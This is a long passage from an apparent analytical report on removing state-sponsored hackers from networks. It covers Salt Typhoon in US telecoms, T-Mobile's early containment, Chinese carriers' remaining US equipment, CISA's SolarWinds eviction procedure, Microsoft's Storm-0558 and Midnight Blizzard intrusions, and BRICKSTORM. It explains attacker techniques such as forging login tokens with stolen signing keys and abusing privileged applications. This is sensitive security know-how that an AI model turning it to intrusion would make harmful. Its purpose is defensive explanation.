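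Weak login controls made the intrusion worse. In a letter, Senators Wyden and Warner cited credentials reused across network devices and the failure to require a second proof of identity from the most powerful administrators. If one password opens many routers, intruders who capture it can get into all of them, and the company has to replace the credentials everywhere at once.

Investigators also had few specific traces to look for, as Silas Cutler of Censys complained. The joint advisory lists some, including file names, port numbers and addresses the group had used, and provides rules for monitoring software. These help most against an intruder that has not changed its habits since the agencies published them. The group presumably reads public advisories and can switch to a different access list number. Checking whether one router has logged in to another, which the agencies say should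 rarely happen in normal administration, will probably stay useful for longer.

Even if the intruders were removed, they could return through devices exposed to the internet. Censys counted more than 200,000 such devices, most of them in the United States, of four widely used kinds that Salt Typhoon is known or thought to have attacked. The number fell by only 25% between October 2024, when the break-ins were in the news, and April 2025. Censys did not claim that all of these devices were vulnerable, since a device can be visible from the internet and fully patched.

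The group can also come back through routers it has taken over in US homes and small offices, so that its traffic appears to come from an American customer. Galante says that US authorities' legal powers are much harder to use once the traffic comes from US addresses.

Intruders could also get in through flaws that nobody has found yet, and a model like Mythos Preview would help find them. Researchers at the University of Florida, including Kevin Butler, tested software that runs the core of 4G and 5G networks by feeding it unexpected data. They found more than a hundred flaws in widely used versions. Most would let an attacker cut off mobile service in an area, and a smaller number could give remote access to the core of the network. A strong model could probably find more, and faster. But Nathaniel Bennett, a student on the project, spent months contacting the people responsible for the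 software and wrote most of the repairs himself, because many maintainers lacked the staff or skill. Some never replied, and for some software the team could not find anyone responsible. There is no report that Salt Typhoon used these flaws, and it has little need to while some routers still have default passwords.

### T-Mobile, which caught the group early

T-Mobile faced the same campaign and seems to have escaped most of the damage. In November 2024, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the hackers had reached a limited number of devices, including a router that T-Mobile owned and ran (*T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak*, Insurance Journal, 2024). The company noticed them exploring, apparently looking for a way deeper into the network, and removed them before they reached customer data.

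More details came out in August 2026. According to SC Media, T-Mobile's security staff had been searching for suspicious activity for months when Jeff Simon, the security chief, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. T-Mobile had announced in November 2024 that it had severed its connection to the wireline provider, which it believed "was – and may still be – compromised". The cable was presumably all or part of that connection.

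In 2024 T-Mobile could not say for certain who the attackers were. In 2026 it named Salt Typhoon in *T‑Mobile presenta su transformación en ciberseguridad en un nuevo informe*, a Spanish-language announcement of a report on its security programme. The hackers had posed as a trusted router at the edge of its network, a technique the company had never seen before.

The cut worked more because of timing than technology. The hackers had been in for a short time, had reached only a few devices and, as far as T-Mobile could tell, had one way in. Cutting one connection would not remove a group that has altered hundreds of routers over several years and holds the administrators' passwords. A telephone company also can't cut many of its links and still provide service.

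Cutting the link contained the intrusion, but to complete the eviction T-Mobile also had to make sure that the few devices the hackers had touched held no altered settings. Bloomberg's sources said the company was highly confident that the method of access was gone. Like the other carriers' claims, this is the company's own judgement, but it is easier to believe because T-Mobile knew where the hackers had come in and had few devices to examine. The hackers were still inside the network of the wireline provider at the other end of the link.

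Simon told Cybersecurity Dive in December 2024 that T-Mobile's earlier security overhaul deserved part of the credit. The company now says that nearly all its staff log in with physical security keys and no longer have passwords. If so, an intruder recording logins on its network would gain much less than on the networks the agencies describe. The announcement is partly an advertisement and rests on internal figures, but the approach is directly relevant to stopping an intruder who depends on stolen passwords, and it needed no AI model or advance knowledge of any flaw.

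### Equipment that Chinese carriers left in US data centres

Salt Typhoon used other companies' networks without permission, while Chinese state-owned carriers legally had their own equipment in the United States. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC, on security grounds, refused or withdrew the authority of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom to provide certain telephone services, but it did not make them remove their equipment. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings*, published on 4 August 2026, describes what remained, using company records obtained by subpoena and eight interviews under oath.

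Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* reports that China Telecom's US subsidiary still had ten sites with equipment and connections to other networks, in seven metropolitan areas. Huawei had made about a quarter of the subsidiary's transmission hardware. China Mobile's records listed 39 such sites in 27 facilities, and China Unicom was in about ten data centres. Staff in mainland China or Hong Kong controlled many technical decisions. China Telecom's US subsidiary kept no traffic records of its own, so its employees could not tell whether the parent company had changed a route that ran through their equipment.

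The committee argues that these remaining connections could have helped Salt Typhoon. US carriers' networks had routine pathways to data centres and equipment that may have been linked to the three Chinese firms (Insurance Journal, 2026). The most specific evidence comes from routing data, which show the networks that traffic crosses to reach an address. Every eight hours from 22 to 25 September 2024, the committee checked the routes to 58 groups of addresses that CISA had linked to Salt Typhoon's servers. China Mobile International's network appeared on those routes at least 192 times.

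The routing data are evidence that China Mobile carried traffic to the servers, which the committee says helped keep them reachable, but they are weak evidence of anything more. A large international carrier appears on the routes to a great many addresses, most of them harmless, so the 192 would be much stronger evidence if it were clearly higher than the count for ordinary servers nearby. The committee does not claim that the data definitively tie the company to Salt Typhoon, or that staff at China Mobile's US arm knew of the campaign. It also does not show that the hackers entered any US carrier through the Chinese equipment.

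According to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*, Li Yan, of a state-run research institute in Beijing, objected that the committee had shown no causal connection. He cited analyses by Cisco, Microsoft and a Singaporean agency that, he said, found no sign that Chinese carriers' infrastructure had served as a stepping stone. Li is not a neutral judge, but he is right that the committee has not published evidence of causation. His objection does not affect the findings about equipment and foreign control, which rest on the companies' own records and testimony.

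The committee also counted nearly 109,000 incidents between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong claimed US internet addresses without authority, which can divert traffic through those networks. More than 4,200 involved networks that China Mobile controls. The committee concedes that some of these incidents may be due to mistakes or poor management, which are common causes. It reports that in November 2023 China Unicom signed a cooperation agreement with Integrity Technology Group, the company behind the Flax Typhoon break-ins. The agreement links a carrier to a hacking contractor more closely than anything in the routing data does, although Flax Typhoon is a different group from Salt Typhoon.

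Better software on the US side would not remove the carriers' equipment, whatever that equipment did in 2024. Its owners installed it openly and control it from abroad, so removing it takes legal and physical action. The committee wants Congress to give federal agencies authority over such equipment, require logging until it is gone, and pay to remove and replace some of it. Marc Rogers, a telephone security veteran who agrees with many of the proposals, thinks wider replacement is economically unrealistic and compares it to "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one".

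The existing programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in US networks gives some idea of the scale. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, and the FCC later approved cost estimates of about $4.98 billion. ComplexDiscovery reports that by mid-June 2026, recipients had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 top-priority applications. Recipients could identify the equipment by its manufacturer's name, which is far easier than finding one extra address in a router's settings.

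## SolarWinds: the official procedure for removing a state intruder, and its cost

In 2021, CISA wrote a step-by-step eviction procedure for federal agencies that Russia's foreign intelligence service had penetrated. It is much more detailed than the later advice to carriers to remove all of Salt Typhoon's access at once, and it shows roughly how much work eviction takes, even for a government that can call in experts and order its own agencies to act.

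### How a software update let the intruders in

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages computer networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the intruders were inside SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019. From February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds sent out in Orion updates between late March and early June. After a customer installed the update, the code stayed inactive for about two weeks, then sent information about the customer's systems to the intruders' servers. The intruders used this information to choose which customers to pursue.

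SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the update, but that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among those compromised. A security firm found the first evidence in November 2020 and made it public in December.

Installing updates promptly is the usual defence against break-ins, but here the intruders got in through an update. An excellent flaw-finding model would have helped a customer little, because the back door was not an ordinary programming mistake. A model that inspected finished updates for hidden functions might have caught it.

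Once inside, the intruders went after the victims' identity systems, the central services that check who users are before letting them into email, files and other systems. In many large organisations this is Microsoft's Active Directory, often linked to Microsoft's cloud services so that one login works for both. An intruder who controls it can pose as any employee, in some cases by forging login tokens. The SolarWinds intruders used the link between the identity system and the cloud to get past the second proof of identity and into the victims' cloud systems.

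Removing Orion therefore did not remove the intruders. On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected versions. The US Department of Justice believes the intruders had access to some of its email accounts from about 7 May to about 27 December. They reached accounts in 27 US Attorneys' offices (federal prosecutors' local offices), including the accounts of at least 80% of staff in the four New York districts. In an earlier statement, the department said it had learned of this activity only on 24 December. Neither December date shows when the department disconnected Orion, but an intruder with working access to the email accounts no longer needed Orion.

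### Before eviction: how far did the intruders get?

CISA published the procedure on 14 May 2021 as *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. CISA wrote it for agencies that had run an affected version of Orion and had evidence that the intruders had gone beyond first contact. These agencies had until 16 July 2021 to finish the procedure, or 90 days from discovering such activity if they found it later.

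The first phase is mostly investigation. The agency must plan it over channels outside the compromised network. Staff then work out which systems trust one another. CISA treats all machines that have a trust relationship with the affected Orion software, or share any account credentials with it, as one network. This includes a branch office that uses the same administrator password, even if it never installed Orion.

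Staff then list every credential that the Orion server stored or used and trace which systems each one gave access to. If the agency cannot confirm that all use of these credentials was harmless, it must assume that the intruders hold the most powerful administrator credentials on that server. An agency that cannot trace every foothold therefore has more work to do.

The amount of extra work depends mainly on whether the intruders compromised the identity systems. According to CISA, if they obtained administrator credentials or forged login tokens, repairing individual machines and accounts will probably not remove them. The affected agency should then rebuild the identity systems and treat everything that relies on them as compromised. CISA adds that rebuilding the whole environment is often the safest course against this group.

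Investigators also check the settings of every network device that the Orion server managed. They have to check both the settings in use and any that the device could load when it next starts, since an intruder might have altered only the second set.

In the rest of the phase, engineers prepare the network for the eviction. They delete firewall rules that nobody can justify, reduce the number of machines with direct internet access and make it harder for one workstation to connect to another. They also arrange for as many computers as possible to be switched on during the eviction, so that each one receives the changes. CISA calls this "especially tricky" because many staff work remotely on laptops that are not always connected. It suggests confining these laptops to a small separate network until someone has checked them.

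### Eviction: three to five days without the internet

The agency begins the second phase by cutting its network off from the internet. The intruders direct their software from outside, so this stops them from sending instructions, watching the changes or replacing what the staff delete. The staff need an accurate list of the agency's connections, because missing one may leave the intruders a way in and cutting the wrong one may stop a critical service.

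CISA insists that agencies complete the remaining steps fully and in order. It does not explain every choice, but most of the reasons are easy to infer.

1. Staff reset the secret that protects Windows logins. When a user logs in to Active Directory, the system issues a ticket that other machines accept instead of a password. An account called krbtgt holds the key that protects these tickets, and a thief who has the key can make a ticket for any user. Changing that user's password does not stop the forgery. Staff must reset the krbtgt password twice, because Active Directory remembers the previous password as well as the current one. They must also let the first reset finish before starting the second, which can take a long time on a large network.

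2. Staff delete the malicious programs they have already found, which they can do while the resets spread. They then reload network devices with clean software from the manufacturer where possible and restart them. CISA puts this after the resets, since restarting routers too early could interrupt them.

3. The agency cancels any second-factor device or token that nobody can account for. Staff then wipe and reinstall every machine that the intruders altered. If the intruders read data on a machine but show no sign of having changed it, the agency may be able to leave it alone. Any credential found on a compromised machine is at risk, and CISA counts any system that the account later opened as compromised too, so the list can grow as the work proceeds.

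4. Staff take back control of the administrator accounts. They delete unnecessary ones, require a second proof of identity and give administrators separate computers that they use only for administration.

5. Only then do staff change the passwords of administrators, ordinary users, automated services and network devices. They also replace the secrets that routers share with login servers, which Salt Typhoon was able to recover from stored configurations. If staff changed the passwords before cleaning the machines, a surviving program could record the new ones.

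6. The agency cuts the link between its own network and its Microsoft cloud services, so that an intruder left in one cannot return to the other. It creates administrator accounts that exist only in the cloud and then cancels all existing login tokens. In the opposite order, an intruder who still had an administrator account might simply issue new tokens.

7. Staff restart all servers and workstations, check that every task is complete and keep unfinished machines off the network.

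CISA says the whole process requires three to five days offline but gives no breakdown. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting for changes to reach every machine, since a computer that misses one could keep an old password or a malicious program.

An agency can avoid a complete shutdown if it can definitively identify every compromised machine, account and system and take only those offline. An agency that knows less about the intrusion has to take more offline. CISA warns that identifying everything compromised is hard when stolen credentials are widespread, because the intruder's activity will often look like an employee's.

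For a government department, several days offline means delayed work and suspended public services. A telephone company could hardly follow the first step. A company that sells access to AI models over the internet would have to interrupt its sales or keep the service running separately, which would be safe only if it were sure the service was free of intruders.

### After reconnection

Senior managers decide when to reconnect, after staff report what they have done and what remains unfinished. CISA expects this report to include "assumed residual risk", so even an agency that has completed every step cannot be certain that the intruders are gone.

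Over the next 60 days, the agency requires administrators to use dedicated computers. Their most sensitive powers now expire after a set time, and they must prove their identity again to renew them. Staff also remove unnecessary programs, services and internet connections from the servers that run Active Directory. CISA warns that these changes will probably disrupt business by breaking some established ways of working, and it tells agencies to plan tests for such failures.

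The 60 days apply only to this work on administrator controls. Monitoring for the intruders starts as soon as the network is back online and has no end date. CISA refers to the "hours, days, and weeks" after reconnection and then asks for extended vigilance, because the group had shown "extreme patience" in returning to its victims. Staff look for administrators behaving unusually, such as using a tool they have never needed before. CISA says comparing activity with normal behavior in this way is often the only way to notice an intruder who uses valid accounts. It works only if the agency knows what normal administration looks like, and if the intruder was already there when the agency recorded this, the record may include the intruder's activity.

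### What each phase costs

| Phase | Investigation | Technical work | Decisions and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before eviction | Trace accounts, search logs, check device settings | Tighten firewalls, extend monitoring | Set up separate communications, pay for any outside help, tolerate the intruders meanwhile |
| Eviction | Verify that every step is complete | Wipe machines, reload device software, replace credentials | Stay offline for three to five days, suspend services |
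| After reconnection | Watch for unusual behaviour, with no end date | Restrict administrators' powers over 60 days | Decide when to reconnect, accept the remaining risk, repair broken routines |

CISA describes these costs in terms of time and disruption and gives no dollar estimate. In March 2021 it had already warned managers, in *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, that the intruders might be "deeply burrowed" and that fully evicting them would be costly and complex. It asked managers to weigh this against the long-term risk of leaving the intruders in place, and to consider hiring a firm with experience of such groups. A manager might reasonably balk at this, because the shutdown is certain and immediate, while the harm from quiet spying is uncertain and may never become public.

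The first phase and the long watch at the end depend most on investigation, where faster analysis would help. Much of the rest depends on people with the authority to stop services and on staff who can reach the machines. Some of the technical work could run automatically, but the business would still be interrupted.

### How the victims fared

The agencies took months to respond. GAO found that in June 2021, half a year after the discovery, CISA was still helping several agencies remove the intruders. By August, four agencies had finished the first phase and had either completed the eviction steps or planned to, in both cases "with deviations". Another four had completed only the first phase and reported that they did not have to go further. GAO does not explain the deviations, although CISA regards every step as necessary. GAO also describes no agency that carried out the eviction exactly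 as written, so there is little public evidence about how well the full procedure works.

Missing records made the first phase harder. Six of 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA could not collect enough data to determine what had happened on their networks. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, but the intruders had been inside for months before anyone noticed. An agency without enough logs can still rebuild its systems, but it may not be able to tell which emails the intruders read or which machines they reached.

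GAO concluded that CISA's work gave "a degree of confidence" that the intruders had gone, but that they might still have undiscovered access in agencies and companies. In *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022), Carolyn Maloney, the committee's chair, said this alarmed her. She was promoting a federal cybersecurity bill at the time, but she described GAO's findings accurately.

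CISA had been careful about what it promised. Eric Goldstein, a senior official at the agency, wrote in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that the procedure would help to "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder kept a foothold.

The agencies had a much easier time with a second incident. In March 2021 Microsoft announced that attackers were exploiting unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and the US government later blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers could install a small program on the server that kept their access open after the owner patched the flaws. All 23 civilian agencies patched or disconnected their affected servers and searched for signs of intrusion. None reported a major incident, and GAO treats their response as complete. The case shows how much less there is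 to do when the intruder has not settled in. The attackers may never have got far into these agencies, though, so it doesn't show that removal is easy when an agency acts fast.

A US think tank fared worse. The SolarWinds group had gone unnoticed in the think tank's network for several years, and after the security firm Volexity removed the intruders, they came back twice. According to Help Net Security's *SolarWinds hackers’ capabilities include bypassing MFA*, they returned first through a flaw in the think tank's Exchange server and later through Orion. In Reuters' *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months* (2020), Steven Adair of Volexity describes what is probably the same case. His team had almost finished removing the intruders when it noticed that they had broken back in and gone straight to the email system.

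The think tank's case came before CISA wrote its procedure, so it doesn't test that procedure. It also partly supports the idea that a lead in finding flaws helps defenders. If the intruders needed a new flaw to return, the first removal may have succeeded, and fixing the Exchange flaw sooner could have kept them out that time. The same fix would not have stopped the tampered Orion update. The intruders may also have come back with useful knowledge of the network. During the second intrusion they got past the think tank's two-factor authentication, and CISA's later list of secrets to replace includes those that generate second-factor codes.

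The group remained active. TechTarget reports that the security firm CrowdStrike saw it operating in 2021 and found that its techniques had let it stay hidden for months and sometimes years. One technique was to steal browser cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, which a thief can often use without a password. This is strong evidence of how well the group hid, but it would count against CISA's procedure only if the victims had followed it.

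In January 2026 CISA closed ten emergency directives, including the one that had required agencies to carry out the procedure. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* reports that CISA closed it because it had achieved its objectives, no longer matched current risks and had become obsolete as practices changed. Smith (2026), in *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*, took the closures as a sign that the immediate risks had passed. That seems fair for Orion itself, but closing a directive is an administrative decision and does not prove that every former victim's network is clean.

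### CISA's newer eviction tools

CISA has since tried to make eviction easier to plan. Its *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a free tool on 30 July 2025, which the research organisation MITRE built under contract. Unlike the 2021 procedure, which was for one Russian campaign, the tool can produce plans for other intrusions.

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* has two parts. COUN7ER is a database of more than 100 actions that defenders can take after a break-in. Each entry explains what the action should achieve, what staff must prepare and what might go wrong. Playbook-NG is a web application where a defender enters the intruder's techniques, either as codes from a standard catalogue or as a written description. It returns a list of matching actions, which the defender can export and later update with new findings. CISA also provides templates for particular campaigns.

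Jermaine Roebuck, who led threat hunting at CISA, said that organisations had struggled to identify the right steps and put them in the right order. A tool that produces a plan within minutes could save days for a small organisation that has never faced a state intruder. But the plan can cover only the techniques that the defender enters. If an intruder has also registered a second-factor device that nobody has noticed, the defender will not enter it, and the application will recommend an action against it only if that action also deals with something the defender did find.

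The 2021 procedure covers this gap better in one respect, because an agency that cannot rule out the worst case must assume it and replace credentials even where it has found no sign of an intruder. CISA also warns that some actions in COUN7ER may need expert knowledge and could cause devices or systems to fail. Carrying out the plan still takes the same staff and interrupts the organisation's work just as much.

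## Microsoft: access through stolen keys and passwords

CISA's SolarWinds procedure requires agencies to replace credentials even without a sign of theft. Attacks by two state groups in 2023 and 2024 gave Microsoft reason to do the same. A Chinese group forged logins with a stolen key, and a Russian group guessed a password and later used secrets it found in stolen email. Microsoft sells security software and already knew of both groups, but US investigators judged that it lacked protections its main competitors had.

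### A key that could sign anyone in

When someone logs in to a web service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a small piece of data that the browser then sends instead of the password. The identity system signs each token with a signing key, a secret number that only it should hold. The mail service checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them, and accepts any token that passes (Microsoft, 2023). A thief with the signing key can therefore create a token in any user's name and open that user's mailbox without logging in, so the user's password and second proof of identity offer no protection.

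The Chinese group, which Microsoft called Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no system to alert staff to old keys that were still valid. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, gives the fullest account of the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

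The key should have opened only consumer mail. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, and in 2022 its mail system started using that list. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail developers assumed that a shared library checked which kind of account each key was for. The library did not, so the mail system let a token signed with a consumer key open a government employee's mailbox.

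This case did involve an unpatched flaw, and a model that reviews code might well have found it. Fixing it in 2022 would have protected the 22 breached organisations' work mail, which probably held the most valuable messages. It would not have protected the 503 personal accounts that the group also opened, because the group would still have had the key, which was valid for those accounts.

### Whose mail the group read, and who noticed

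The group's victims in May and June 2023 included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, in the weeks around Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. The key and the flaw together gave the group access to almost any mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft believes the group limited its use of this access partly to avoid detection.

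The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that used a log of every program that opened a mailbox. Another rule compared mailbox access with what was normal. On 16 June 2023 Big Yellow Taxi produced several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

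Microsoft supplied the log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had one, and the Commerce Department did not. Microsoft told the department on 23 June that it was a victim and then switched on the better logging, which recorded only new activity. CISA later reproduced the group's method of copying mail and concluded that an intruder could not avoid leaving entries in that log. A defender can therefore catch forged logins without finding any malware, provided it keeps the right records and somebody reads them. The board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail.

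### A theft that Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key. They included an insider who took it when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how the group got the key. It said that the system that signs consumer logins crashed in April 2021, and that an automatic copy of its memory wrongly included the key. Staff then moved the copy to a less protected network, where the group reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs to confirm this, because it had not kept them long enough. In March 2024 it corrected the post, saying that it had never found a memory copy containing the key. The board criticised Microsoft for leaving the error in place for months, since customers were relying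 on the explanation to judge their own risk.

Microsoft still thought that staff mistakes had most likely let the key leave the signing system, and that the group had most likely reached it through the engineer's account. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Charlie Bell, Microsoft's head of security, was still writing of the methods "we suspect the actor used".

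The group did break in through the engineer's account, though Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this to the key. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a login for its corporate network, and the group captured a login token and used it to get in. Between April and August 2021, the group looked for documents on how Microsoft manages identities.

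If the group did take the key during that intrusion, it could still use the key 21 months after the intrusion ended. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule in March 2021, the key would already have stopped working when the group stole it.

### Why cancelling the key was quick

A service accepts a token only if it still accepts the key that signed it, so withdrawing one key blocks every token that a thief has signed with it or signs later. Microsoft could do this without searching its customers' computers, asking them to install anything or tracking down each forged token, but it had to clear stored data in other systems that still relied on earlier tokens.

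By Microsoft's timeline, blocking the group's tokens took about a week. On 26 June the company stopped its web mail from renewing them, and the next day it blocked business mail tokens signed with the stolen key. It finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the last of the old tokens, for consumer accounts, on 3 July. (The board dates the key's cancellation to 24 June in one place, which seems to conflict with its own finding that Microsoft discovered the key's role on 26 June.) The group almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that it had lost its access.

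Microsoft took longer to work out which secret the group held than to cancel it. For the first ten days, it assumed that the group was using ordinary methods, such as stealing genuine tokens from victims' devices. On Microsoft's early advice, the UK's NCSC spent two days collecting phones and other devices from British victims, but this did not help the investigation.

Microsoft then revoked every consumer signing key that had been valid at the time and replaced signing keys for business accounts. The board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Replacing them all made any other stolen signing keys useless without anyone having to identify them.

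Microsoft could not explain how the group had stolen a signing key, so it did not know whether the group could steal the new keys the same way. Microsoft replied that it now creates its keys on better isolated systems and had seen no sign of the group using any signing key since. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than it sounds, because the group may have held a key for two years before anyone saw it in use.

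### Midnight Blizzard: from a guessed password to source code

Five months later, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard entered Microsoft's corporate network. The US and UK governments identify the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, which also carried out the SolarWinds intrusions. According to Microsoft (2024), the attack "was not the result of a vulnerability" in its products, so perfect patching would not have stopped it.

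In late November 2023 the group tried common passwords on a limited set of accounts. Microsoft says the group made few attempts on each account to avoid a lockout, and sent them through home internet connections so that they looked like ordinary users' traffic. One password worked on an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity.

From there Midnight Blizzard took over an old test application that still had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate network. Such an application can have its own permission to open other people's accounts, so it needs no user's password. The group created more applications and a user account to approve them, then used the old application to give the new ones access to staff mailboxes. It read the mail of senior managers and of security and legal staff, looking at first for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

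Microsoft detected the group on 12 January 2024 and announced the intrusion a week later. Changing the test account's password would not have been enough to remove the group, because the new applications also gave it access. Microsoft warns that intruders can use such applications to keep their access after losing the account they started with.

In January Microsoft reported no evidence that the group had reached its source code. By March Microsoft (2024) had found that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying passwords and similar secrets that some customers and Microsoft staff had emailed each other. Some of its activity, including password guessing, rose as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it runs for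 customers.

Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that Microsoft was still trying to evict the group. In a filing to the US financial regulator, the company wrote that the group "used and continues to use" what it had taken.

### Why the theft outlasted the break-in

Removing Midnight Blizzard's applications in January could stop the group from reading new mail, but the secrets in the mail it had already copied still worked, and the group could try them from anywhere.

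Someone had to find those secrets before they could be cancelled, so Microsoft searched the stolen emails and warned customers as it found their passwords and keys. It could not change most of these itself, because they gave access to the customers' systems.

On 2 April 2024, more than eleven weeks after Microsoft detected the group, CISA's *ED 24-02* told US agencies to act immediately on any password, token or key that they knew or suspected the group had. By 30 April they had to reset the credentials in the affected applications, shut down applications they no longer used, and search their login records for signs that anyone had misused the stolen secrets. Agencies whose emails the group had taken also had to work out the full content of those emails and assess the damage, even if Microsoft had found no secrets in them.

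CISA acknowledged that much of this depended on Microsoft telling agencies which credentials the group had exposed. The directive covered only civilian federal agencies, although CISA (2024) warned that other organisations might have lost emails in the same way. A small company that had once emailed a password to Microsoft's support staff would have had to rely on Microsoft to notice that the password had been exposed.

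Nobody can cancel stolen source code, so the group can study it for flaws for as long as the code stays in use. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview also started from source code. If attackers get models of that strength, code they stole in 2024 could become more useful to them. Microsoft could limit this by checking the same code first with a strong model, so a lead would still help after the theft.

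### What replacing every credential involves

Cancelling one known credential can take seconds. But an owner who does not know which credentials an intruder has must replace every one the intruder could have reached, and the work varies by type of credential.

| Credential | What the owner does | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Staff passwords | Resets them and requires a second proof of identity | Staff need a safe way to receive new ones, since the intruder may be reading their mail |
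| Login tokens already issued | Cancels them all, so that everyone logs in again | Other systems may hold stored copies |
| Passwords and keys that programs use | Issues new ones and updates every program | A program that nobody remembered stops working |
| Applications with their own permissions | Deletes unknown ones and cuts excessive rights | Malicious ones can look like ordinary business software |
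| Signing keys | Publishes new keys and withdraws the old | Every service that checks logins must accept the new keys, or users cannot log in |
| Secrets shared with customers or suppliers | Warns the other side, which makes the change | The owner has no control over when that happens |

The owner has to start with a complete list of credentials, and the ones most likely to be missing are those nobody uses any more. The account and the application that let Midnight Blizzard in were both left over from testing. Copies of credentials also end up in places where they don't belong, and Microsoft admitted in March 2024 that its investigation had revealed limits in the tools it uses to find them. A stronger model might find more of them, since it could recognise a password in an ordinary sentence.

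As in the SolarWinds procedure, the owner has to clean machines before changing most passwords. Replacing credentials can also cause outages. After one in 2021, Microsoft became so wary of changing consumer keys that it stopped, which left the 2016 key valid. A careful owner keeps the old credential working until every program has switched to the new one, but a thief can go on using the old one during that time.

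Cancelled credentials can still help detect intruders. After Microsoft withdrew the 2016 key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any new token with that signature had to come from the group. Microsoft saw the group try and fail to make new tokens, and it used the signature to trace the group's activity. An owner who replaces every password can likewise watch for attempts to use the old ones, although some will come from employees who forgot the change.

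Malware copied keys from some Cisco network controllers, and their owners have the same work to do on a smaller scale. They have to replace the keys on each affected controller and make sure other equipment stops accepting the old ones.

### Making stolen credentials expire

Regularly replacing keys and passwords limits what a thief gains from a theft that nobody has noticed. The board suggests that cloud companies change their signing keys automatically, for example every month. On that schedule, a key stolen in the summer of 2021 would have been useless by the autumn. Google also records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject a token it never issued even if the signature is valid. The board notes that Google and other providers redesigned their identity systems after Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, an attack that Google has since linked to the group behind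 Storm-0558.

A company can also keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the machine connected to it may be able to request forged tokens, but should not be able to copy the key. Evicting the intruder would then stop them from forging new logins, which eviction does not do if they have already stolen the key.

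Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) dates the move of its signing keys to such protection, with automatic replacement, to September 2024, 15 months after the State Department's alert. Moving the signing service took longer. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* describes the move of every key as complete, but The Hacker News reported in April 2025 that Microsoft was still moving the signing service for business accounts to better protected machines. Both can be true if the keys moved first. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* put the move of the service at about 95% complete in November 2025.

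## BRICKSTORM and Volt Typhoon: intruders who stayed unseen for a year or more

Microsoft noticed Midnight Blizzard about seven weeks after the group began guessing passwords. Some Chinese intruders have stayed hidden for much longer. One group puts a program called BRICKSTORM on equipment where security software usually does not run. Another, Volt Typhoon, prefers to use stolen accounts and the tools already on its victims' systems, so it leaves little code of its own to find.

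### A back door on machines that nobody watches

BRICKSTORM is the back door that intruders installed after using Dell's fixed password. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) is Google's main account of it, based on break-ins that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025. The victims were mostly law firms, technology companies, sellers of online software and firms that do office work for others. Google attributes the break-ins to a suspected Chinese group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups. The intruders could use some victims to get into their customers' networks, and the stolen data might help them find new flaws.

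The intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average. The usual figure for cyberattacks is 11 days, according to Assured (2025), though that presumably includes ransom attacks, in which the attackers announce themselves.

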